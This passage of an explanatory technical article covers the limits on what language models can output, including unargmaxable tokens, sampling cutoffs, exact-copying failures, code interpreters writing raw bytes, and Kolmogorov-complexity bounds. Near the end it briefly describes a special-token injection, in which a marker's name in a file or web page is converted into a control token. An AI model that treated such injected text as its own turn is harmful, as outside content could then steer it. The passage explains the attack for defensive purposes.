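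One example is a model with four tokens, A, B, C and D, and an internal state of two numbers. The vectors of A, B and C form a triangle, and D's vector lies inside it because $w_D = \tfrac12 w_A + \tfrac14 w_B + \tfrac14 w_C$. The table shows the scores for the state $h = (1, 0)$, which points in the same direction as D's vector.

| Token | Output vector | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | 4 | 93.6% |
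| B | (0, 4) | 0 | 1.7% |
| C | (−4, −4) | −4 | 0.03% |
| D | (1, 0) | 1 | 4.7% |

A is the most likely token here, and for any other direction of $h$ one of A, B and C is more likely than D. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, will therefore never write D. Plain sampling still draws D 4.7% of the time in this state. In general, the probability of such a token cannot exceed one half, because some other token is always at least as likely.

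Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, checked how often this happens. For each token, their exact method uses linear programming either to find an internal state that gives the token the highest score or to prove that none exists. It also handles models that add a fixed bias to each score, for which the simple convex-hull condition is not enough. They found no tokens that can never score highest in seven language models, including GPT-2. Thirteen of 143 translation models had some, mostly single characters and noisy fragments that hardly affect a translation.

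Real models largely avoid this problem because their internal states have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and in so many dimensions a vector rarely falls inside the hull of the others. With 10,000 random output vectors, Grivas and colleagues expect no such tokens once the state has more than about 30 numbers. A 2023 forum post reported "unspeakable" tokens in GPT-2, but its author later warned of a bug in the code and thought that fewer tokens were unspeakable than the post had suggested. For closed models, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) points out that customers can search for such tokens using only the provider's outputs. On the available counts, this rarely causes failure, and a model can often spell the same string with other tokens.

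### Sampling rules that discard tokens

Top-p, min-p and top-k sampling all discard unlikely tokens before each draw, but they don't all keep the same tokens in the four-token example. Top-p sampling with $p = 0.9$ keeps only A, because A alone has more than 90% of the probability. Min-p sampling with a threshold of one tenth also removes D, which would need at least one tenth of A's probability, or 9.4%. Top-k sampling with $k = 2$ keeps A and D. Whether the model can produce D therefore depends on the sampling rule, even though D's score is the same under all three.

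Developers can also combine the rules. *Say Anything but This* (Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee, 2026), a study of word replacement, used a top-p of 0.9 with a top-k of 50. Settings like these often exclude an under-trained token with a probability below 1%. If a wrong token has a probability of 95%, top-p removes every other token, so repeated attempts can't produce the right one.

The rules discard tokens rather than whole strings, so a discarded token rules out a string only if every other way of splitting that string into tokens also contains a discarded token. Long and unusual strings are more likely to be ruled out because they have more steps at which a token can be discarded.

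Temperature affects which tokens top-p sampling keeps. It divides all scores by a number $T$ before softmax, so a high temperature makes the probabilities more even without changing their order. At $T = 4$, token A falls to about 51% and D rises to 24%. If the software applies temperature first, top-p sampling at 0.9 now keeps A, D and B. Whoever controls the sampler can restore discarded strings by changing this setting, without retraining the model.

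### Copying exactly

A model may fail to reproduce a string even when every token in it is in the model's vocabulary. *Copying Under Repetition*, from October 2026, found that frontier models copy strings of random lowercase letters almost perfectly, but often write too many or too few letters when a string contains long runs of the same letter.

The difference probably comes from how models copy. They find where the last few letters they wrote appear in the prompt, then write whatever comes next there. In random text, a short stretch of letters usually occurs only once, so this finds the right place. In a run of 3,000 identical letters, every place matches, and the model has to track its position to stop at the right point.

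*Copying Under Repetition* proves that some models cannot copy long runs of a repeated letter. The proof covers models whose only information about position is a bias on attention (the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text) that stops changing beyond some distance. Because computers round numbers, adding the same small amount repeatedly eventually stops changing the sum. After enough repetitions, one more letter does not change the scores for the next token, so a model that correctly writes the last letter will then write another instead of stopping.

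Most current models encode position with a different method, called RoPE, which the proof does not cover. In the paper's experiments, small models with RoPE also failed on long runs, but a small model with another encoding copied nearly perfectly up to about 5,000 letters. The weakness therefore depends on the design and does not apply to all transformers.

Repetition also causes copying errors in less extreme strings. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy strings of two symbols and to turn lists of measurements into Python lists. They deliberately chose repetitive strings. On longer inputs, exact accuracy often fell well below 50%, although the inputs were well within the models' context windows. In a further test, the researchers repeated a block of 4 to 10 symbols up to a length of 1,000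 and then flipped some symbols at random. The more blocks survived unchanged, the less often the models copied the string correctly.

In a more practical example, *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested whether models could copy lists of numbers into the code they wrote. Averaged over all models, 63% of the numbers appeared in the output for lists of 100, 16% for lists of 300 and 7% for lists of 500. One model, gpt-oss-120b, copied every list of 100 perfectly, but no model produced a perfect copy at 300 or 500. Several had a median of zero at 500, meaning that more than half of their runs contained none of the expected numbers. These models more likely left out the list or replaced it with something else, because errors in individual digits would not produce that pattern.

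These tests use different strings and models, so they give only a rough idea of progress. By October 2026 the best models had nearly solved random text of up to 3,000 characters, but repetitive text was still hard for the frontier models that Wen and colleagues had tested in July. The repetition test in *GlitchPatch* directly compares two versions of one model. Qwen3.6-27B failed to repeat 17,377 tokens, and its successor Qwen3.8-27B failed to repeat 16,884, about 3% fewer in a vocabulary of the same size.

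### Editing characters inside tokens

A model can copy a token without information about its letters, but it needs that information to spell or edit the token. Qwen3.8-27B correctly repeated 6,822 tokens that it could not spell. It repeated and spelled another 5,745 correctly but miscounted their characters, which a short program would count correctly every time. Tang and colleagues turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning and limited each answer to 64 tokens, so these figures describe quick replies.

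*Say Anything but This* looked at another mismatch between tokens and text. Ayoobi and colleagues bracketed 5% of the words in news articles of 100 to 600 words, skipping very common ones such as "the", and told open models to replace only the bracketed words. In over 11,000 trials, the models either replaced the word, left it unchanged with the same token, or wrote the same word with different tokens. They call the last result a phantom edit. For example, a model might turn the single token "unbelievable" into "un", "bel" and "ievable". Phantom edits occurred in every model family and at every size tested.

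Ayoobi and colleagues conclude that the models mistake a new token sequence for a new word, but their data allow a simpler explanation for many cases. In Gemma3-4B, 72% of phantom edits swapped one token for another single token, often the same word with or without a leading space. A word usually has a leading space in running text but none directly after an opening bracket. A model that copied the word and dropped the bracket would therefore produce a phantom edit without confusion about the word's meaning.

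When Ayoobi and colleagues blocked the tokens that had produced phantom edits, phantom edits fell to between 0% and 5% of trials, and most models left fewer words unchanged. They take this as evidence that the models could find suitable replacements all along. But blocking those tokens also removes an easy way to copy the original word, so the improvement would be likely whether or not that interpretation is correct.

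## How does a code interpreter remove these limits?

When a model writes the eight-byte PNG signature into a chat window, the decoder replaces the first byte, 89, and the saved text has ten bytes. A model with a code interpreter can write one line of Python instead:

```python
open("sig.png", "wb").write(bytes.fromhex("89504E470D0A1A0A"))
```

All 62 characters in the line are from ASCII, the set of 128 characters that UTF-8 stores as one byte each. The text channel therefore delivers the line unchanged, and running it creates a file with the correct eight bytes.

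### From tool call to bytes on a disk

The model generates the line as part of a tool call, whose format depends on the provider. According to Lambert, as of May 2026, Anthropic's interface represented a call as a "tool_use" block and OpenAI's newer interface represented it as a "function_call" item. Every byte of the call is below 80, so the decoder accepts them all. The surrounding software then passes the line to the interpreter.

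Up to this point, the signature's first byte exists only as the digits 8 and 9, two characters that UTF-8 stores as the bytes 38 and 39. The function `bytes.fromhex` reads them as the number 137 and stores that value in memory as a single byte. It converts the other seven pairs of digits the same way. The setting "wb", for "write binary", makes Python save the bytes unchanged rather than treat them as text. No UTF-8 decoder handles them between memory and disk, so no replacement character appears and the file contains the exact signature. The `write` function returns the number of bytes written, so the only output returned to the model may be the character "8".

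A model can also write bytes as decimal numbers. W3C's *PNG (Portable Network Graphics) Specification* (1996) lists the signature as 137 80 78 71 13 10 26 10, and Python's `bytes` function accepts a list of such numbers. A PNG file needs a series of chunks after the signature, each with a checksum that depends on the chunk's contents. A model asked for a red square can call a graphics library in a few lines of code, and the library will produce the chunks and checksums.

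### Every file has a program

The same line works for any file. Let $b_1 b_2 \cdots b_n$ be any finite byte sequence, and let $h(b)$ be the two hexadecimal digits of the byte $b$. Putting $h(b_1)h(b_2)\cdots h(b_n)$ between the inner quotation marks gives a program that writes exactly this sequence. Its length in characters is

$$46 + 2n,$$

where 46 counts everything in the line except the digits. So if a model can write plain ASCII and the interpreter accepts numeric byte values, every finite byte sequence has a program that outputs it.

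This also works for models whose vocabularies are missing byte tokens. A model with only 243 byte tokens has no token for the byte FF, but it can write the letter F twice. T5 might also be able to write the line, which contains none of the characters that researchers found missing from its vocabulary. But it could not wrap the line in a JSON tool call, because JSON needs curly braces, which T5's vocabulary lacks.

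Like the two-line proof about byte tokens, this argument shows only that a suitable text exists. For a one-megabyte photograph, the program has about two million characters, two for each byte. Base64 is denser, using four characters for every three bytes, but the program would still have about 1.3 million characters.

### The limits one at a time

The table lists the limits from the last two sections, along with random sampling, and gives a piece of Python for each.

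| Limit | Effect of code | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes that are not valid text | Removes it | `bytes.fromhex("89")` |
| Names of special tokens | Removes it for files | `first_half + second_half` |
| Under-trained tokens | Eases it | `"Solid" + "Gold" + "Magikarp"` |
| Exact copying | Removes it if the program can read the original | `shutil.copy("a.txt", "b.txt")` |
| Counting characters | Removes it if the program has the right string | `len("fortawesome")` |
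| Length | Eases it for outputs that a short program can compute | `"a" * 3000` |
| Random sampling | Removes it if the interpreter has a working source of randomness | `secrets.randbelow(100) + 1` |

A model that writes documentation about a special token can trigger a command by accident if software searches the model's text for the token's name. The model can avoid this by writing a program that joins two halves of the name, so the whole name appears in the file but not in the model's own text. The file never contains the special token itself, because files contain bytes rather than tokens.

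**Under-trained tokens.** A program can assemble " SolidGoldMagikarp" from well-trained pieces, so the faulty token no longer blocks the output. But a model that misreads such a token in the request will put the wrong word into its program. Code then helps only if the program can get the word from another source, such as an uploaded file. These conclusions are inferred from how the failures arise, not from a test of models with code.

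**Counting and spelling.** To spell a token with code, the model only has to repeat it in quotation marks and pass it to a function such as `list`, which separates the letters. The interpreter works on characters, so it doesn't matter how the tokenizer split the word.

**Length.** Models often lose their place in a long run of one letter, but `"a" * 3000` writes exactly 3,000 of them. Wen and colleagues built some of their hardest copying tests from a rule that is just as short. They started with one symbol and repeatedly replaced the string $s$ with $s + c + s$, where $c$ is a random new symbol. Ten rounds give a string of 2,047 symbols, which this program reproduces from 11:

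```python
s = "0"
for c in "1011001110":
    s = s + c + s
```

A model that has seen only the finished string would first have to discover the rule that generates it. Most files follow no such rule and cannot be produced by a program much shorter than themselves, for a counting reason explained in the next section.

### Copying with and without the model in between

A program can copy a file of any size exactly, because the contents never pass through the model. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* gives the example of a user who asks a model to attach a meeting transcript from Google Drive to a customer's record in Salesforce. The model reaches both services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside services. With ordinary tool calls, the transcript enters the model's context as the result of the first call, and the model has to write it all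 out again in the second. For a two-hour meeting, this could add 50,000 tokens, and Anthropic warns that models may make mistakes when they copy long documents between calls. If the model writes a program that fetches the transcript and passes it on, the text stays in the interpreter's memory, and the model sees only what the program prints.

Code does not provide this benefit when the model has to type the data into the program, as in the tests with long lists of numbers. If a model had a 99% chance of copying each number correctly, independently of the others, it would have only a 0.7% chance of copying all 500 numbers correctly. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* therefore recommends leaving exact copying to ordinary software, for example by keeping the numbers in a separate data file and comparing checksums.

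Models don't always use code in the way that would help. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (April 2026), Laban, Schnabel and Neville tested models on long series of edits to real documents from 52 fields. Each edit came with an instruction to reverse it, so a perfect model would end with the original document. For example, a model would split an accounting ledger by category and then merge the parts. After 20 edits without tools, GPT 5.4 had preserved 71.5% of the content by their measure. With tools for reading files, writing files and running code, it preserved 68.3%. Across four models, the loss was an average of 6 percentage points greater with tools than without them.

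This is partly because the models mostly rewrote whole files with the file-writing tool, which requires the model to generate every character again. Use of code execution rose from 10% for GPT 4.1 to 45% for GPT 5.4, the best of the four. The benchmark also leaves out edits that a short program could do alone, and Laban and colleagues describe their tool software as basic. The result is therefore weak evidence about copying by program, but it does show that giving a model an interpreter doesn't guarantee exact copies.

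### Random numbers

A language model can be bad at picking random numbers even though sampling software draws every token at random, because the draw is only as even as the probabilities that the model assigns. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 200 times for a uniformly random whole number from 1 to 100. It answered 42 in 78% of the calls, where a fair draw would give 1%. For numbers from 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 about half the time.

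A higher temperature can't correct this. In some of their tests with two or more options, the scores of the top two tokens differed by more than 14. At temperature $T$, the probabilities of two tokens whose scores differ by 14 have the ratio $e^{14/T}$. To get a 70/30 split, one would need

$$e^{14/T} = \frac{70}{30}, \qquad T = \frac{14}{\ln(7/3)} \approx 16.5,$$

but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. At that setting, the second option would still come up less than once in a thousand draws.

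Other models have similar habits. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, a paper from October 2026, reports results for 33 combinations of instruction-tuned model and test condition. In 30 of them, the most common pick from 1 to 5 was 3, and in 28, the most common pick from 1 to 10 was 7. In all 15 usable pairs of a model before and after instruction tuning, the tuned version's picks were less evenly spread.

*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De et al., 2026) shows how this can do harm. The researchers told Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one per request, each with equal probability, and repeated the request 1,024 times. An attacker who always chooses the least-inspected server would succeed 75% of the time against a guard that chose uniformly at random, but 99.9% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

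The models can do the arithmetic needed to pick from a list at random, but they need to be given a random number. When Gu and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the number 0.6394 and a list of seven colours, it multiplied the number by seven and correctly took the fifth colour, purple. GPT-4o was also far better at describing a distribution than at drawing from it. Its answers missed the target by an average of 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it drew one value per call, and by 0.03 when it listed the probabilities. With a code interpreter, a model can list the options and their probabilities and have Python's `random.choices` make the draw.

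According to *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), it is already common practice to have a model write Python that calls a random-number library. This can still produce repeated results, because most such libraries compute their numbers from a starting value, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models run code, the programs set no seed, and separate runs gave the same results, probably because each run began with a fresh interpreter in the same state. Telling the models to use the current time as the seed mostly solved this, though Gemini 2.5 did not always follow the instruction, and runs that started almost simultaneously could still be biased. Python's `secrets` module needs no seed because it takes random numbers from the operating system.

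### What returns to the model

A program can write any bytes to a disk, but its printed output returns to the model as text, which the tokenizer splits into tokens again. If a program prints the raw PNG signature, the software that reads its output may replace the 89 just as a chat window would. The model could then wrongly conclude that the file is damaged. To check the file, the program should print the bytes as digits:

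```python
print(open("sig.png", "rb").read().hex())
```

This prints 89504e470d0a1a0a, which the text channel carries without loss.

Under-trained tokens can return in the same way. A program may save " SolidGoldMagikarp" correctly, but if it also prints the string, the tokenizer encodes it as the under-trained token, and the model may misread the correct result.

Special tokens pose a greater risk, because if a printed file contains the name of one, the tokenizer can convert that name into the real token. *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens* (Willison, 2024) demonstrates this with the marker that opens the assistant's turn in Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. By default, the tokenizer converts the marker's name into the single control token 32001, but another setting makes it split the same characters into six ordinary tokens. Software that adds tool results to a model's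 context needs the second behaviour, because otherwise a web page or file containing the name could make the model treat outside text as part of its own turn.

Long results also take up context. Lambert notes that systems have to shorten, summarise or split them, so the model may receive only part of what a program printed. The model then has to copy anything it includes in its reply, such as the photograph's hash, token by token. This copying is unnecessary if the user can download the file that the program wrote.

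### What can still fail

The software has to accept the model's call before any code runs. Ronacher (2026) found in *Better Models* that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes added invented fields when they called the editing tool of Pi, a coding agent. The edits were usually correct, but Pi rejected the calls and prompted the model to try again. Older Claude models did not add such fields. Many providers can prevent these errors by blocking tokens that would break the agreed format.

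The program also has to be correct. A small change to the PNG line is enough to spoil the file:

```python
open("sig.png", "w", encoding="utf-8").write("\x89PNG\r\n\x1a\n")
```

Here Python treats 89 as a character code instead of a byte. UTF-8 encodes that character as two bytes, C2 and 89, so on Linux the file has nine bytes and no image viewer will open it.

Numeric codes help only if the model knows the right numbers. A model has probably seen the PNG signature many times, but the number of a particular Korean syllable is harder to recall. Aident AI's *Claude Code Korean Text Corrupted?*, a company blog post, relays a user's report from August 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes wrote Korean text in tool calls as numeric codes. In all 45 test runs where it did so, some of the codes were wrong, but they stood for other valid syllables, so the decoder raised no error. The mistakes mostly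 disappeared when the user told the model to write the Korean characters directly.

A code interpreter lets the model notice mistakes like these. After printing the nine bytes, the model can compare them with the signature and write a better program. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger models checked intermediate results and revised failed attempts more often.

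Finally, the interpreter has to allow the operation. Anthropic advises developers to run a model's code in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with limits on resources. Depending on its settings, a sandbox may forbid writing files, stop a long calculation or delete everything at the end of the conversation, so even a correct program can leave the user with nothing to keep.

### Narrower tools

Most tools remove far fewer limits than a code interpreter does. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a tool as a function that runs outside the model and is called when the model generates the function's name and inputs. The inputs the function accepts and the outputs it returns therefore determine what the model gains from it.

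| Tool | What the model supplies | What the tool produces | Can the model choose every byte of a file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | A formula | A number | No |
| Search engine | A query | Existing documents | No |
| Text-file writer | Characters | A file with those characters | Only if the file is valid text |
| Image generator | A description | A picture | No |
| Code interpreter | A program | Whatever the program computes | Yes, within the sandbox's limits |

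A calculator can return the number 137, but it can't put a byte with that value into a file. A search engine can find text that the model could not have written, but the model still has to copy any part it quotes.

A tool that writes text files has the same trouble with the PNG signature as the faulty Python line, because it receives characters and encodes them itself. It can also corrupt ordinary text if it picks the wrong encoding. Users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, have reported this problem with Chinese text. *Agent Write/StrReplace tools encode non-ASCII content as GBK on disk despite files.encoding=utf8* reports that the editor's file tools used GBK, an older Chinese encoding, where other programs expected UTF-8. *Bug Report* describes similar damage on Windows and adds that the same text came out correctly when a program in the terminal wrote it.

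In *The replace_file_content tool corrupts the conversation*, manteins traced a replacement character in Google's Antigravity editor to an edit that had cut the three-byte Japanese character 性 in two. The fault occurred with both Gemini and Claude models, which suggests that the editing tool caused it, although Google's support staff could not reproduce it. manteins switched to Python scripts for Japanese files.

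Image generators produce valid image files, including the signature and checksums, from a description in plain words. The language model that writes the description doesn't choose the exact pixels or bytes, so a program is better for drawing a chart with a bar exactly 300 pixels high. Some picture formats, such as SVG, need neither tool because they describe shapes in text. A model can write an SVG drawing directly into a chat window, and the user can save it as a working image.

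## Which outputs stay out of reach even with a code interpreter?

One line of Python can write any file if the line contains the file's bytes. But within a limited token budget, a model can write only so many programs, so it can't produce most large files unless the program gets data from outside the model.

### Counting the possible calls

A model that generates $n$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$ can write at most $V^n$ different calls, because it has $V$ choices at each step. Suppose the tool is deterministic, always starts in the same state and takes no outside input, such as random numbers, the time or network data. Each call then leads to exactly one output, so there are at most $V^n$ outputs.

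Splitting the $n$ tokens over several calls doesn't help. Each call's result depends only on the model's tokens in that call and earlier ones, so the model's own tokens still determine everything that happens.

For a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and a call of 1,000 tokens, the number of possible calls in bits is

$$\log_2\!\left(200{,}000^{1{,}000}\right) = 1{,}000 \times \log_2 200{,}000 \approx 17{,}600,$$

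or about 2,200 bytes. A one-megabyte file has 8 million bits. The calls can therefore reach at most $2^{17{,}600}$ of the $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ possible files of that size. To have a different call for every one of these files, the model would need at least 454,000 tokens.

At an equal token count, a deterministic tool without outside input does not raise the ceiling on the number of different outputs. A reply of 1,000 tokens has the same ceiling of $V^n$ with or without the tool. The tool does change which outputs the model can reach and how long they can be. For example, the expression `bytes(10**9)` creates a gigabyte of zeros, far more than 1,000 tokens could spell directly. But each different output needs its own call, so there can't be more outputs than possible calls. In practice the number of outputs is below the ceiling in both cases, because many token sequences spell the same text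 and many programs crash or write the same file.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs $x$ and then stops:

$$K(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}$$

Here $p$ is a program, $|p|$ is its length, and $U$ is the programming language it is written in. The choice of language changes $K$ by at most a constant that does not depend on $x$, because a program can begin with an interpreter for another language.

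A gigabyte of zeros has a very low complexity for its length. Most long strings don't, and the reason is again a matter of counting. The number of programs shorter than $m$ bits is at most

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \cdots + 2^{m-1} = 2^m - 1,$$

while there are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits. As *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) concludes, the fraction of $n$-bit strings with a complexity below $n-k$ is less than $2^{-k}$. Fewer than one file in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the file itself. In the other direction, a program can always contain the string and print it, which costs only a constant number of extra bits. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) combines the two facts to show that more than 99% of strings of any given length have a complexity within a constant of that length.

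These fractions describe files picked at random. The files people want usually have patterns, but the patterns may not shorten the description enough. *Algorithmic information theory* gives the example of a record of biased coin tosses. The record's complexity grows in proportion to its length, but more slowly than for a fair coin. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, each toss takes about 0.47 bits to describe on average. A typical record of 8 million tosses then needs about 3.75 million bits, which is more than 200,000 tokens.

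### What lifts the bound

If the tool also receives $m$ bits from outside, there are up to $V^n \times 2^m$ combinations of call and input. For 1,000-token programs to produce every one-megabyte file, $m$ must be at least 7.98 million, or 99.8% of the file's size. The table lists possible sources of these bits.

| Source | What it adds | When it yields one particular megabyte without patterns |
|---|---|---|
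| More tokens | At most 17.6 bits per token | After at least 454,000 tokens |
| Random bits | As many bits as the program requests | Only by luck |
| Files already present | Their contents | If the file is among them, perhaps in another format |
| Network data | Whatever a server sends | If a server has the file |
| Other people | Whatever they type or upload | If someone supplies the file or a way to get it |

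A clock is also an outside input, though a small one. A day has 86.4 billion microseconds, so a program that takes its seed from the time of day in microseconds gains about 36 bits.

For files and network data, the relevant quantity is the *conditional complexity* $K(x \mid y)$, the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ when it has $y$ as input. If $y$ is a disk that holds a photograph, a one-line program can copy the photograph, however complex the image is. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* lists two rules that hold up to a constant. Extra input never makes the shortest program longer, and for any computable function $f$,

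$$K(f(x)) \le K(x) + K(f).$$

A program can therefore transform the data it finds, but the result can't contain more information than the data and the program together. A short program can compute the 256-bit SHA-256 hash of the photograph if the file is on disk, but no short program can be expected to recover the photograph from the hash alone, because on average $2^{7{,}999{,}744}$ different one-megabyte files share each hash.

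Pass (2026), in *The Value of a Prompt*, applies the same idea to language models, with the model itself in place of the programming language. For a model that answers without a separate thinking stage, the value in bits of a prompt $p$ for an output $z$ is

$$\log_2 \frac{P(z \mid p)}{P(z)},$$

so a prompt worth $b$ bits makes the output $2^b$ times as likely. For a model that could otherwise only guess the photograph's hash, a prompt that contains the 64 digits and asks for a copy is worth nearly 256 bits. For models that think first, Pass also gives a prompt credit for the thinking it saves. The same approach covers models with tools.

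A short input can make a much longer output possible. Pass compares a one-word prompt that triggers a long output to a short key that unlocks a long encrypted message. If an encrypted archive is already on the disk, a user who types a 12-character password may give the model access to gigabytes of data. Without the password, a program could in principle try every key, but it might never finish.

### Some random file or a particular one

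Python's `os.urandom(10**6)` returns a million random bytes from the operating system. A model that writes them to a file can produce any possible one-megabyte file, each with probability $2^{-8{,}000{,}000}$. All of these files are in the support of the model with its tool, but each is too improbable to be in the empirical support at any threshold that anyone could test.

Random bytes from a code interpreter are enough for a user who wants a new encryption key, since any random bytes will do, but they will never give a user this morning's photograph. *Algorithmic Statistics* proves more generally that deterministic processing of one string can't increase the information it carries about another, apart from what the processing program itself contributes, and that randomized processing can do so only with negligible probability. For instance, a program has about a one-in-a-million chance of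 matching 20 more bits of a target by luck.

A shared supply of random data doesn't help either. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, describe a form of complexity in which the writer and the reader of a description share the same random string. This string could be a large file of noise in every sandbox. But for any fixed file, there are no more short programs than before, so most strings still have no short program that produces them.

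### Short programs that are hard to find

Even when a short program exists, a model may be unable to find it. The following program has fewer than 100 characters and writes a megabyte that looks random:

```python
import hashlib
open("noise.bin", "wb").write(hashlib.shake_256(b"my secret seed").digest(10**6))
```

SHAKE-256 is a public procedure that expands a short seed into as many bytes as needed. Anyone who knows the seed can regenerate the file, but someone who has only the file sees no pattern in it. If the seed were 32 random bytes, no known method could recover it from the file in a feasible time. The file has low complexity because a short program can generate it, but the model can't make use of that without the seed.

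No program can compute $K(x)$ for every string, partly because some candidate programs run forever and no general method can identify them. A time limit removes that obstacle but leaves a search problem. Goldberg and colleagues discuss the task of deciding whether any program of at most $s$ bits outputs a given string within $t$ steps. If secure one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, as much of cryptography assumes, no algorithm solves every case of this task in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Trying every program is infeasible even for short programs, since there are about $10^{198}$ strings of 100 printable ASCII characters.

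### The KoLMogorov Test

In *The Kolmogorov Test*, Yoran, Zheng and colleagues at Meta (2025) measured how well language models find short programs. They gave models a sequence of up to 128 bytes, written as numbers, and asked for the shortest Python program that produces it. A program counted as correct only if it reproduced the sequence exactly and finished within five seconds.

The real data were Wikipedia text, human DNA and recorded speech. The speech was in three encodings, one of which (MFCC) keeps only the main features of the sound. The synthetic sequences came from running random programs in a small language with operations such as counting up, repeating, reversing and interleaving, so a program that generates each sequence was known in advance.

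The study prompted GPT-4o and three sizes of Llama 3.1, and trained its own models, called SeqCoder, on up to a million pairs of synthetic sequences and programs. The table gives the share of correct programs.

| Data | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | SeqCoder-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, 16-bit | 69.5% | 35.6% | 0.1% or less |
| Speech, 8-bit | 36.4% | 15.0% | 0.1% or less |
| Speech, MFCC | 83.8% | 29.6% | 0.1% or less |
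| DNA | 50.3% | 24.8% | 0.1% or less |
| Text | 54.2% | 6.5% | 0.1% or less |
| Synthetic | 44.7% | 33.3% | 92.5% |

The prompted models' scores on real data mostly measure copying. A program that lists the input numbers counts as correct, and when Yoran and colleagues read samples of correct programs for real data, more than 95% did little else. These failures are also weak evidence of missed patterns, because a fragment of 128 bytes may have no short program. Gzip, a standard compression program used as one baseline, made the DNA fragments 18% larger on average. A second baseline, which used a language model's predictions to compress the data, shrank the same fragments to 75% of their size, but decompressing them requires the whole model.

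The synthetic sequences are better evidence because a known program generated each one. GPT-4o failed on 55% of them, while SeqCoder-8B, a much smaller model, failed on 7.5%. So the rules could be found from the numbers, and GPT-4o missed them or made mistakes in writing them down. In a sample of 25 wrong programs by GPT-4o, 24 misused an operation, for example by repeating a number too many times. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, did only slightly better, failing on 47.0% of a smaller sample.

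Even a correct program can take up more space than the data it produces. GPT-4o's correct programs for synthetic data were on average 65% larger than the data when both were compressed with gzip. SeqCoder-8B's were 44% smaller than the gzipped data, but they were stored in a compact code designed for the small language. As plain text, the programs of the smaller SeqCoder-1.5B took up more than five times as much space as the data. For sequences this short, a model that writes ordinary text would use fewer tokens by listing the numbers than by writing a program. The experiment tests whether models can find the rule, and programs would save tokens only for longer sequences.

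An interpreter could help by letting the model run a program and correct it. Yoran and colleagues tested a limited version of this with SeqCoder, running each line and showing the model the result before it wrote the next. Accuracy rose slightly on speech and fell on synthetic data. But they had trained the model only on correct programs, so it had no training in fixing mistakes. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about current agents, which routinely test and revise their code.

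The test's official leaderboard, *The KoLMogorov-Test*, had no results for newer general-purpose models in June 2026. All the scores therefore come from models released in 2024, and today's models may do much better. The leaderboard's rules forbid programs from accessing the internet, because a program that could download the data would not need to find its pattern.

A related test, *CodeGolf Bench* (Padwal, 2026), evaluated nine models on code golf, in which programmers solve a set problem in as few characters as possible. The models included some from early 2025. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an average percentile of 70.97 among human solutions in Python and C++, using its best result from ten attempts at each problem. People had often found shorter programs than the model did, but part of the gap comes from problems the model failed to solve, which scored zero. The task is easier than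 the KoLMogorov Test in one respect, because the problem statement explains what the program should do.

A model can use a code interpreter to search for a pattern instead of finding it by looking at the data. *Lossless Tensor Compression as Program Synthesis* (2026) describes Brevis, a system that searches for small programs that exactly reproduce a tensor, a large array of numbers such as a model's weights. It restricts the search to a small special-purpose language and tries likely programs first. A similar search by a model would succeed only if the language can express the pattern briefly and the search reaches the right program before time runs out.

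## What has been proved about the gain from tools?

A deterministic tool without outside input can't increase the maximum number of different outputs that a given number of tokens can select. But it can make a very unlikely output likely, or make a long computation fit within a token limit. Researchers have proved several such results, each with its own assumptions about the model, the tool and what counts as an output.

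### Training without tools

Lin and Xu start from an earlier theorem about training. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model answers questions, a program checks the answers, and training raises the probability of replies that pass. In the first version of their paper, from July 2025, Wu and colleagues argued that such training can't add any correct reply to a model's support. If $q$ is the model before training and $\pi$ the model after it, then for every prompt $x$

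$$\mathrm{supp}(\pi(\cdot \mid x)) \subseteq \mathrm{supp}(q(\cdot \mid x)).$$

Their proof goes through training step by step. At the start, the two models are identical. If a reply has probability zero at some step, the model never writes it, so the checker never rewards it. They conclude that its probability is still zero after the next update.

That conclusion doesn't follow for a neural network, because all its replies depend on the same weights. Rewarding one reply also changes the probabilities of replies the model has never written. If the sampler discards a token because it is slightly too unlikely, training on other replies may raise the token's probability enough for the sampler to keep it. The theorem does hold for replies that contain a character missing from the vocabulary.

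Wu and colleagues acknowledge that softmax leaves no exact zeros, and they add a second theorem with a threshold. Take a correct reply whose starting probability is at most $\tau$, and suppose that training has so far moved the model by at most $\delta$, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. After the next update, the reply's probability is at most

$$\gamma + (1-\gamma)\,e^{\beta}\left(\tau + \sqrt{2\delta}\right),$$

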